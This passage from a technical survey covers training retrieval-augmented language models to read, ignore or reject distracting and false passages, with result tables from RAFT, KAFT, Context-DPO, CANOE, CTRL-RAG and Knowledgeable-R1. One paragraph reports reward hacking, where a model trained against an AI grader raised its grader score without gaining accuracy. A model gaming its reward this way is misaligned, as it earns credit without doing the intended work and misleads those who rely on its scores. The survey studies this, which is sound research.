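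A gain of 1.1 points may not justify running two full models. The rule also checks only whether a passage is present, and in a retrieval system nearly every question comes with one. When the search finds nothing useful, the question would still go to the model with the weaker memory, which was trained on relevant passages and would have had little practice recognizing unhelpful ones.

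## Building fine-tuning data from questions and passages

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning to give a model practice with unhelpful passages. They train it further on questions, passages and the answers they want it to give. The choice of passages largely determines whether the model learns to read them, answer from memory or just copy from them.

For RA-DIT, Lin and colleagues wrote each fine-tuning example as a single text consisting of the word "Background:", a retrieved passage, the question and the answer. They randomly varied the labels before the question and the answer so that the model wouldn't depend on one format. If a search returned three passages, they made three examples, each with one of the passages and the same question and answer.

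The loss covers only the answer. For a passage z, a question x and answer tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | z, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The formula gives the model no credit for predicting the passage. It rewards anything that makes the answer more probable, whether or not that involves reading the passage. If each training passage names only one person, the model can succeed by copying that name, and if it already knows the answer, it can ignore the passage.

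### One question in four versions

The table shows how a developer could turn the question "Who is the president of Peru?" into four different training examples.

| Version | Passages | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Useful passage | "Keiko Fujimori took office as president of Peru on 28 July 2026." | Keiko Fujimori |
| Distractors only | "The president of Peru works in the Government Palace in Lima." "Martín Vizcarra was president of Peru in 2018." | Depends on the recipe |
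| Mixed | All three passages above, in random order | Keiko Fujimori |
| Counterfactual | "Martín Vizcarra took office as president of Peru on 28 July 2026." | Martín Vizcarra |

A model given only the useful passage can succeed by reading it, copying from it or remembering the answer. The mixed version contains two names, so a model that doesn't remember the answer has to compare the dates to choose between them. In the counterfactual version, the remembered answer is wrong, so the model has to use the passage. When all the passages are distractors, the developer has to decide whether the model should answer from memory or decline to answer.

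### Whether to leave out the useful passage

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions about a fixed collection, such as a company's documents. They paired each question with a useful passage and four distractors, but removed the useful passage from some examples while keeping the answer. Depending on the dataset, the model did best when 40%, 60% or 100% of the examples included the useful passage.

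Removing the passage forces the model to memorize the answer. This can help when users will later ask about the same documents, as RAFT assumes. It is less useful for a collection that changes every week, because the memorized answers go out of date. The test always supplied the useful passage, so it doesn't measure how well the model answers when the search misses that passage.

On HotpotQA, the RAFT model scored 35.3%. A model tuned on the same kind of questions without passages, and given them only in the test, scored 4.4%. The untuned model scored almost zero with passages, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong style. Some of RAFT's advantage over untuned models therefore comes from learning the expected format. On PubMedQA, which has yes-or-no answers, RAFT led the model tuned without passages by only 1.7 points.

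Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on questions paired equally often with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for another question. They compared it with a model trained only on top results. Averaged over three datasets, the model trained on the mixture scored 0.2 points higher when tested with top results, 0.4 higher with low-ranked results and 3.2 higher with random passages.

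Including irrelevant passages in the training data thus protected the model against bad search results without making it worse at using good ones. On Natural Questions, just 1,000 training questions were enough. With the top search result, the tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7 on that dataset, while an untuned 70-billion-parameter model scored at most 42.4.

### What to teach when the search fails

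RA-DIT trains the model to predict the correct answer even when the passage is useless, which Lin and colleagues hoped would teach it to fall back on memory. For comparison, they tuned another model on the same tasks without retrieved passages. With ten retrieved passages and no worked examples in the prompt, the average score on six tasks was 44.3 before tuning, 47.8 after tuning without passages and 51.0 after tuning with them. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untuned model did best, at 56.6, and the two tuned models scored 55.6 and 55.8.

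One of RA-DIT's test questions shows a risk of this approach. It asks how many people lived in the coastal town at the end of Australia's Oxley Highway in June 2016. Given a passage about a different road, the model tuned with retrieved passages answered "10,000", while the model tuned without them answered "I don't know". A second passage contained the correct figure, 45,698. RA-DIT runs the model on each passage separately and weights the answers by their probability. The model had given "10,000" a probability of only about 0.07%, so the final answer was correct. A system that supplied only the first passage would have shown the user the guess.

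Yoran and colleagues also trained their model, Llama 2 13B, to give the correct answer when the passages were irrelevant. To avoid teaching it to make things up, they first removed single-step questions that a large GPT-3 model couldn't answer. This filter is rough, since Llama 2 13B may not know everything that GPT-3 knows.

In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) instead trained the model to respond to an irrelevant passage by repeating the answer it had given from memory before tuning, whether or not that answer was right. They call the method knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT).

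This choice matters because the gradient on the target answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 2% and its own wrong answer 70%. The factor is then 0.98 for training on the true answer, but only 0.30 for training on the model's own. The irrelevant passage can't help the model predict the answer, so the larger update mostly teaches it to store facts and ignore the text.

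Li and colleagues measured the effect using passages that contradicted facts all their models had memorized. The table shows how often two models gave the passage's answer. None of these versions was trained on counterfactual passages.

| Training data | T5 XXL | PaLM 62B |
|---|---|---|
| True answer taught with every passage | 37% | 15% |
| Model's own answer taught when the passage doesn't mention the true one | 51% | 20% |
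| Same, with a stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 54% | 33% |
| Same, without TriviaQA | 69% | 52% |

The model did better on false TriviaQA passages when its training data contained no TriviaQA. Removing TriviaQA helped because its passages come from a search and often mention the answer without supporting it. This problem wouldn't show up in RA-DIT's tests, which measured accuracy with ordinary passages.

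KAFT has its own drawbacks. It preserves the model's mistakes, and a developer has to build a new dataset for each model. A later section covers a third option, teaching the model to decline to answer.

### How hard the distractors should be

A random passage is easier to dismiss than one that seems relevant to the question. For the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?", Yoran and colleagues give the example of a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a different character on the show. When low-ranked search results misled their model on Natural Questions, its wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time, compared with 37% for random passages.

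Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a score for how misleading a passage is. They give a model the question x and a passage z without the answer, tell it to decline if the passage doesn't answer the question, and calculate

distraction(z, x) = 1 − p(decline | x, z)

A score of 0.9 means the model has a 90% chance of answering anyway. It might be repeating something from the passage or answering from memory. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so the researchers use it mainly to rank passages for the same question.

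They found candidates in three ways, removing any passage that contained or implied the correct answer:

- They took the highest-ranked results of an ordinary search.
- They subtracted the answer's vector from the question's vector before searching, to find text related to the question but not to its answer.
- They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages that discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical case, denied a false answer or suggested one tentatively.

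Ordinary search with a reranker most often found the most distracting passage, though another method found a more distracting one for about 48% of questions. Reranking made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting, probably because irrelevant passages that the search system ranks highly are also likely to mislead the model.

Hard distractors lowered accuracy even when the useful passage was present. Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly with the useful passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 73.9% with a hard one. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor. The most distracting passages were largely the same across models, but how distracting they were varied. A passage that wrongly linked Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" to *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distraction score of 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.04 for the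 70B model. A developer should therefore score distractors with the model that will be trained on them.

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each paired with five passages. The table compares training on reranked search results with training on hard distractors.

| Test set | Answer absent, search results | Answer absent, hard distractors | Answer present, search results | Answer present, hard distractors |
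|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.9% | 32.0% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | 18.0% | 21.6% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | 58.4% | 68.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| WebQuestions | 30.4% | 36.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Training on hard distractors clearly improved recall when no passage had the answer, but scores fell by up to 3.9 points when one did. Overall accuracy rose on three of the four test sets and fell slightly on PopQA. The gains were larger for Llama 3.2 3B.

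But harder distractors may not be the only cause. Half of the hard examples had no useful passage. The other training set kept whatever the search returned, and the researchers had already dropped questions for which the search found nothing relevant. The hard set therefore probably gave the model much more practice at answering from memory. Separating the two effects would require both sets to have the same share of examples without a useful passage. A third of the test cases also came from the same procedure as the hard training data.

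The best number of distractors also varies by dataset. When Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT with three retrieved passages, training with three distractors worked best on Natural Questions, and training with one worked best on HotpotQA.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, trained Mistral 7B on two copies of each example, one complete and one with the distractors removed. An extra loss made the model's internal representations of the two copies similar. The gain depended heavily on the quality of the filtering. On questions about scientific papers, the model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.3 when a retriever did the filtering and to 59.6 when human annotators had marked the evidence.

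Recent commercial models leave less room for improvement. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked models 270 questions about long documents, with and without four other documents on the same topic. Adding the four documents lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 70.7% for gpt-5-mini, from 74.4% to 68.2% for grok-4.3 and from 73.3% to 72.6% for gemini-3.5-flash. Four unrelated documents of similar length lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the shared topic did more harm than the added length.

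### Explaining or quoting the evidence

RAFT also trains the model to reason before it answers and to quote the relevant passage. For a question about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, the training answer quotes one sentence connecting the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi. GPT-4 wrote these explanations from the question, passages and correct answer.

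Adding reasoning and quotations to the training answers raised RAFT's score from 25.6% to 35.3% on HotpotQA and from 59.1% to 74.0% on questions about Hugging Face's programming tools. On similar questions about Torch Hub, the score fell from 86.6% to 85.0%. Because the experiment added both together, it doesn't show which of them helped.

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In one of the paper's examples, the tuned model correctly names the screenwriter David Weissman, but its explanation wrongly lists Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni as the stars of *Evolution*. According to the passage, they starred in *The Family Man*.

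*InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on explanations the model had written itself. For each question, the model was given the retrieved passages and the correct answer, and had to explain which passages were useful and how they led to the answer. Results were only slightly worse when the model wrote its explanations without seeing the correct answer.

*Self-RAG* (2023) replaces explanations with short labels. The model learns to mark when it needs a search, whether a passage is relevant and how far the passage supports what the model has written (fully, partly or not at all). A fourth label, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists, rates the usefulness of the whole response. A separate critic model first inserts the labels into more than 150,000 training examples, according to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026). The answering model then learns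 to produce the labels itself, and the system uses them to choose between continuations based on different passages.

Wei and colleagues compared these recipes on Llama 3 8B, which removes the usual problem that each paper tunes a different model.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, no tuning | 62.3% | 71.4% | 56.8% | 43.4% |
| Sample explanations in the prompt, no tuning | 64.2% | 76.8% | 62.1% | 50.4% |
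| Tuning on short answers | 61.0% | 73.9% | 56.6% | 56.1% |
| Tuning on relevant and irrelevant passages (Yoran) | 56.5% | 71.5% | 54.2% | 54.7% |
| Tuning on labels (Self-RAG) | 55.8% | 71.4% | 42.8% | 32.9% |
| Tuning on explanations (InstructRAG) | 66.2% | 78.5% | 65.7% | 57.2% |

Tuning on short answers helped little except on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several steps. On the other three datasets, an untuned model did better when the prompt included a few sample explanations, so it makes sense to try that before paying for fine-tuning.

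The scoring probably exaggerates the advantage of explanations, because a reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, and a paragraph has more chances to include it than a two-word reply. The older recipes may also score low because their data was made for Llama 2, and training a capable instruction-tuned model on weaker examples can make it worse. Newer papers don't necessarily test Self-RAG on a newer model. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* still used the Llama 2 7B version as a baseline in 2026.

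### Training on counterfactual passages

KAFT's training data includes counterfactual passages as well as irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used T5 XXL to generate a plausible false answer to a question, then replaced the true answer with it throughout the passage. In one altered passage, the Warsaw Pact's members meet in Russia instead of Hungary to dissolve the alliance, and the model has to answer "Russia". Its output must also indicate whether the answer came from the passage or whether the passage was irrelevant or missing.

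After this training, PaLM 540B followed false passages 24 times as often as after ordinary fine-tuning. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the rate after ordinary fine-tuning must have been about 4% or lower. The models hadn't just memorized the false answers. When asked the training questions without passages, T5 XL gave the false answer 7.2% of the time, up from 6.1% before training, and PaLM 540B gave it 0.7% of the time, up from 0.6%.

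PaLM 540B also became six times as likely as the ordinarily tuned version to avoid taking an answer from an irrelevant passage. However, this measure doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. When asked how British art survived in Normandy and given a passage about Norman art in Britain, a KAFT model replied "In museums" and labelled the passage irrelevant. That counts as a success, although nothing in the passage supports the answer.

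In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. One training question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. With the original passage, both answers are "Ukraine". After a program changes Ukraine to Brazil in the passage, the passage answer becomes "Brazil" and the memory answer stays "Ukraine". With an empty or random passage, the passage answer is "unanswerable".

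Adding counterfactual examples to the training data raised the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy on counterfactual passages from 66.8% to 79.6%, and adding unanswerable examples as well raised it to 85.0%. The version that gave two answers scored about the same, at 84.9%. Counterfactual examples also helped the single-answer model recognize random passages. It labeled them unanswerable 27.7% of the time when trained without counterfactual examples, and 99.3% of the time when trained on both counterfactual and unanswerable ones.

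The separate memory answer is limited evidence of what the model knows, because training teaches the model to guess. The training target is the dataset's correct answer, whether or not the model knew it. With no passage, the model's memory answers were right 31.1% of the time, but only 7.4% of the time when the correct answer hadn't appeared in the training data.

These gains can also shrink when conflicts differ from the training examples. Goyal and colleagues found that training on altered biographies did not help with altered quotations. A swapped name often looks out of place, so a model can learn to copy the odd name without getting better at reading. The best single-answer model in DisentQA scored 85.0% on altered passages and 78.3% on the originals, although the name it had to find was in the same position in both. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize the altered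 text as unnatural. The DisentQA method also covers only questions whose answers are names, and it uses passages chosen by human annotators, not search results.

Some questions require the model to combine a false premise in the passage with knowledge from memory. If a passage places Brazil between Belarus and Romania, and the question asks what language people speak in the country that borders both, the answer should be Portuguese. The border comes from the passage and the language from memory. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested similar two-step questions and found that simple fine-tuning led to shortcuts or damaged existing knowledge. Some models ignored the premise, while others relied on it too much.

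Developers still use counterfactual data because it counters the tendency of passages that repeat what a model already knows to encourage answering from memory. For this reason, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), for example, trains on ConFiQA, a dataset consisting mainly of counterfactual passages. It is safer to vary how the passages contradict the model's memory and to hold out at least one kind of conflict for testing.

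### Weaker instruction following and indiscriminate copying

Training an assistant on passage-based tasks can make it worse at following open-ended instructions. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat model Vicuna 7B on question answering and summarization with supplied text. Its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, fell by 37.9%.

Short training answers explain some of this. Answers in Natural Questions average 6 tokens, compared with 305 in the instruction data the researchers collected, and GPT-4 may give longer replies higher scores. But when the researchers compared only replies of similar length before and after tuning, the score still fell by 22.0%.

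The damage also occurs in the other direction. After LLaMA 7B had learned to work from passages, further training on instructions without passages cut its faithfulness score on summaries and free-form answers from 0.82 to 0.55. A developer who does passage training before chat training may therefore lose much of what the passage training achieved.

Mixing both kinds of data reduces the conflict. To improve on a simple mixture, the researchers had the model trained on it write several replies to each prompt, scored the replies for faithfulness, task performance and instruction following, and tuned the model on the best ones. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over the simple mixture, while instruction following held steady. A smaller but better selection raised faithfulness by up to 31.3%. The judges that picked the replies also graded the finished model, which could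 inflate the gains, so the researchers also tested it on datasets it hadn't trained on.

Some measures of faithfulness don't detect careless copying. For short answers, *Dancing in Chains* gives full marks to any reply that appears word for word in the passages. A model that answers the Peru question with "Martín Vizcarra" because a distractor mentions his 2018 presidency gets full marks for faithfulness, even though the passage doesn't answer the question. A developer can detect such copying by also checking answers against the answer key and by including questions whose passages contain only distractors.

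Even a model that extracts answers from passages accurately will repeat false claims if its training rewards doing so. DisentQA reports 85.0% accuracy on counterfactual passages, which means that its model took a false answer from the passage 85.0% of the time. A search assistant trained this way would repeat most of the errors it finds on the web.

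## Rewarding a model for using its passages

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good answers but never contrasts them with bad ones. A developer who can tell good answers from bad can instead train the model on that comparison, using either pairs of answers prepared in advance or scores for answers the model writes during training. Both methods make rewarded behavior more common, so to teach passage use, the reward has to be higher for an answer taken from the passage than for the same answer recalled from memory.

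### Two ways to train on comparisons

Preference optimization uses pairs of answers. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a prompt x (here a passage and a question), a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. If π is the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before training, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

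The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At first both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the probability of the rejected one drops faster.

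Reinforcement learning needs no prepared answers, only a way to score them. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the prediction of a second network, trained to predict rewards, instead of the group average.

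Suppose a model answering from memory sometimes says Fujimori and sometimes Castillo. It then receives the report of Fujimori's inauguration and writes four answers. The table compares a reward for correct answers with one that adds 0.4 for using the passage.

| Answer | Reward, correctness only | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori, read in the report | 1 | +1 | 1.4 | +1.30 |
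| Keiko Fujimori, from memory | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.56 |
| Alberto Fujimori, a misreading of the report | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.56 |
| Pedro Castillo, from memory | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.30 |

When the reward depends only on correctness, training reinforces correct answers from memory as much as correct answers from the passages. The bonus favors answers that use the passages, provided the developer can detect that use. When all four answers are correct, every advantage under the correctness-only reward is zero, so a question that the model always gets right does not train it to choose the passages over its memory.

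### What a reward for correct answers teaches

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to run their own searches. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. The model reasons in writing, issues a query, receives three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and repeats this until it answers. The prompt lets the model answer without searching if it needs no further knowledge.

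Their best 7-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, averaged 43.1% on seven datasets. The same kind of model scored 30.4% with ordinary retrieval and no training, and 27.6% when trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine. The model also searched more during training. A reward for correct answers therefore teaches a model to find and read text when its memory falls short, but gives it no incentive to rely on the text when memory is enough.

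As in supervised fine-tuning, the choice of tokens to train on mattered. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the loss. When they included the passages, the average fell to 34.3%.

A test with altered passages shows the limits of this reward more directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right answer and format. The average on four ordinary datasets rose from 46.2 to 53.7. On CofCA, whose questions come with altered Wikipedia passages, the score fell from 59.2 to 57.3, slightly below the model's 58.4 before fine-tuning. The two-point drop may be noise, but the gain on ordinary datasets did not carry over to altered passages.

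### Measuring and rewarding faithful reasoning

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked whether search-trained models reason from what they retrieve. They compared Search-R1 with two other models, DeSA and the one from *ReSearch* (2025), whose reward combines word overlap with the right answer and a check of the format. For each model they measured how often a search followed from the reasoning before it, how often the reasoning after a search made proper use of the results, and how often the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and a text search decided the third. These are the results on HotpotQA:

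| Model (7B) | Correct answers | Search follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

All four models are within three points of each other in accuracy, but the share of their reasoning that uses the search results ranges from 16% to 59%. The paper describes searches as well motivated in every model, which doesn't fit DeSA's 25.6%. A low share doesn't prove that an answer came from memory, because a model can use a passage without mentioning it. The study didn't test the models with altered passages, which is the only way to tell whether an answer came from a passage or from memory.

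Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a combined reward:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning uses results + 0.02 × answer appears in reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too slow and expensive to judge every answer during training, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, to imitate 24,000 of its judgments. The smaller model's judgments matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 test cases. Averaged over seven datasets, the share of reasoning that used the retrieved results rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, and the share of answers that appeared in the reasoning rose from 80.8% to 87.0%. Average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%.

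The same small grader supplied the training reward and measured the first of these gains, so that gain could be inflated. Two other runs suggest that the improvement is at least partly real. A model rewarded only through the text search still improved from 60.8% to 65.2% on the grader's measure, and a model rewarded only through the grader improved from 80.8% to 86.9% on the text search.

The extra rewards started only after one pass through the training data. When the grader's reward applied from the beginning, the grader's score reached 76.6%, but accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 44.7% when the reward was delayed. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. That term may be too harsh, since accuracy was still level with ordinary Search-R1.

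### Rewarding the passage's answer

A developer who wants a model to always follow its passages can reward the passage's answer even when it is false. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called ConFiQA for this purpose. They collected 30,295 facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and then replaced the key names. The dataset has three parts of 6,000 questions each: single-step questions with one altered fact, multi-step questions with one altered fact, and multi-step questions with every step altered.

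In one example, the question is who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the passages, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the US head of state. The preferred response reasons from the passages and answers Komšić, while the rejected response reasons from the real facts and answers Charles III. Both responses include their reasoning, so DPO compares complete chains of reasoning rather than just two names.

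The table shows how often models gave the passage's answer to single-step questions. The prompt in the third column presents the passage as an opinion and adds instructions.

| Model | Untrained | Special prompt | Fine-tuned on preferred responses | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
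| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Bi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can't teach this behaviour well. But KAFT and DisentQA achieved large gains by fine-tuning on counterfactual passages, so the almost unchanged scores in the fourth column are probably due more to this particular setup than to supervised fine-tuning in general. In the later *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), Si, Zhao and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's score on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 70.3% by fine-tuning on their own data, close to the 72.9% they measured for Context-DPO.

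The effect of Context-DPO carried over to Natural Questions passages with swapped names, where the four models gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time. It did not carry over to the multiple-choice questions with false passages in FaithEval, where Si and colleagues found that Context-DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 52.0% to 37.5%. Bi and colleagues also report that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed. Those questions come without passages, so the result shows that the models kept their knowledge but not that they would use it against a false passage.

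Si and colleagues' own method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic questions, also built from Wikidata facts. GPT-4o wrote four kinds of context for them:

- a passage that states the answer directly
- a passage that requires two to four steps of reasoning
- passages for up to three different questions, mixed in random order
- a passage with a false answer

The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the short answer matches the fact in the passage, and the second is 1 if the output has the correct format. To score the long answer, the program replaces the passage with it and runs the model again. The third score is 1 if the model still produces the right short answer.

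Training raised Llama 3 8B's average over 11 tasks from 47.7 to 70.3 when short answers had to match exactly, but some of that gain comes from learning to answer briefly. When replies only had to contain the right answer, the average rose less, from 57.4 to 73.6. The difference was larger on true passages in the style of ConFiQA, where exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7% and replies containing the right answer rose from 59.3% to 84.9%.

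CANOE's Llama scored higher than GPT-4o, which scored 65.3, largely because the tests include several sets of false passages. On ConFiQA, CANOE's Llama gave the passage's answer 80.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better with ordinary search results, at 57.8% against 51.7%, and was more faithful on all three tasks that require long answers.

### Quoting the evidence and depending on it

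In the experiment with CofCA, Wang and colleagues were testing parts of a method called CARE, which trains a model to quote its passages while reasoning. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 7,739 questions from HotpotQA, which has labels for the sentences that support each answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 worked the labelled sentences into it, and markers set off the quotations. Reinforcement learning then needs only questions, passages and answers, with the reward

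reward = 0.7 × overlap with the right answer + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × quotation

The quotation score requires the model to use the markers and checks that all text between them appears in the passages. Training moves gradually from DROP, a dataset of short passages, to the longer texts of MS MARCO.

For Qwen2.5 7B, adding the quotation reward raised the average score on the four ordinary datasets from 53.7 to 55.2 and the score on altered passages from 57.3 to 60.6. The reward helped more when the passage was likely to contradict memory. Adding MS MARCO to the training data raised the score on altered passages to 64.6, so the variety of training texts mattered at least as much as the quotation reward. The full method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on altered passages from 48.1 to 61.8.

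A model can still quote a passage and answer from memory. In March 2026, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, proposed a reward that measures whether the answer depends on the text. For an answer y to a question x with a set of passages D, they calculate

E(y) = log p(y | x, D) − min log p(y | x, D without d)

The minimum is over the passages d labeled as supporting the answer, so E is the drop in log-probability when the most important of these passages is missing. For an answer of T tokens, the reward is E(y) / √T if E(y) is above 1, and 0 otherwise.

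Suppose D consists of the report on Fujimori and the page on Peruvian geography. A model with an outdated memory might give "Fujimori", treated as one token, a probability of 0.95 with both texts and 0.05 without the report. E and the reward are then both log 19 = 2.94. A model with the answer already in memory might still give "Fujimori" 0.90 without the report, which makes E about 0.05 and the reward zero. This method distinguishes use of the passages from use of memory better than any check of the wording, but a model gets no reward for careful reading when the answer is already in its memory.

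The combined version scales this reward to between 0 and 1 within each group of answers and multiplies it by correctness, so wrong answers get no reward. Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. The table gives their accuracy on PRGB, a test that uses placeholders to stop models from answering from memory.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Correctness reward added | Likelihood reward added | Combined reward added |
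|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with reasoning | 84.7% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| 8B, without reasoning | 74.1% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| 30B, with reasoning | 84.5% | 85.9% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| 30B, without reasoning | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 79.3% |

Tan and colleagues report a margin of over three points in every comparison. The likelihood reward alone beats the correctness reward by that much in only one of the four rows, and in another it makes no difference. The combined reward's gain is more consistent, at 1.0 to 3.0 points.

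During training, the model's answers became less probable when the key passage was missing, as expected if it was relying more on the text. Its accuracy without any documents stayed about the same, so training had not erased what it had learned earlier. The method requires labels for the supporting passages and extra runs of the model for every answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it can penalize a correct answer from memory when the document is wrong.

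### Rewarding memory when the passage misleads

Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (ICLR 2026), does the reverse. It rewards the true answer and trains the model to answer from memory when the passage is false.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to reject a false passage, because a model that sees a convincing one may never produce the answer it remembers. Suppose a model remembers Fujimori as president but receives a false page naming Vizcarra. If every sampled answer is "Vizcarra", every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the model.

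Knowledgeable-R1 samples some answers from the question alone and others from the question with the passage. It then treats the answers written without the passage as if the model had written them with the passage in its input. If the passage is false, and the model correctly answers "Fujimori" twice without it but "Vizcarra" twice with it, the pooled rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Within that pool, "Fujimori" has an advantage of +1 and "Vizcarra" has an advantage of −1, so training raises the probability of "Fujimori" when the false passage is in the input.

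Useful passages are common in training, so answers from memory often lose this comparison. To keep the model able to answer from memory, the method multiplies the negative advantages of these answers by a factor β, which is adjusted between 0.01 and 1 during training. On one part of ConFiQA, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps, so a failed answer from memory received only a hundredth of the normal penalty. Much of the method's benefit depends on this adaptive factor. On multi-step questions that the model could answer from memory but whose passages were false, accuracy was 79.6% with the factor, 52.2% without it and 46.5% with ordinary GRPO. When only the passage had the right answer, accuracy was slightly lower than with GRPO, at 69.1% compared with 72.2%.

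The next table gives the paper's results for Qwen2.5 7B on all questions in the hardest part of ConFiQA, whether or not the model knew the answer. Here only the true answer counts as correct. Half of the training passages were false.

| Training | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 8.1% |
| GRPO with passages | 77.4% | 19.7% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.5% | 37.3% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, double weight on answers written with the passage | 78.0% | 32.7% |

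The standard version loses 1.9 points on true passages and gains 17.6 on false ones, so it improves the overall score if more than about one passage in ten is false. The last version beats GRPO on both kinds of passage, which shows that a model can resist false passages better without doing worse on true ones.

The researchers argue that the model learns to recognize unreliable text rather than only learning how often passages are wrong. Their figures only partly support this, because Knowledgeable-R1's lead over GRPO shrank as false passages became rarer in training. On the multi-step questions with one altered fact, its lead on false passages was 17.0 points when half of the training passages were false, 9.3 when a quarter were, and 3.0 when 1% were. A developer with few false passages in the training data can expect a smaller lead.

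Training also raised the model's accuracy on those questions when it was given no passage, from 25.9% to 36.7%. Some of its resistance to false passages may therefore come from knowing more answers rather than from choosing better between the sources.

### One dataset, opposite right answers

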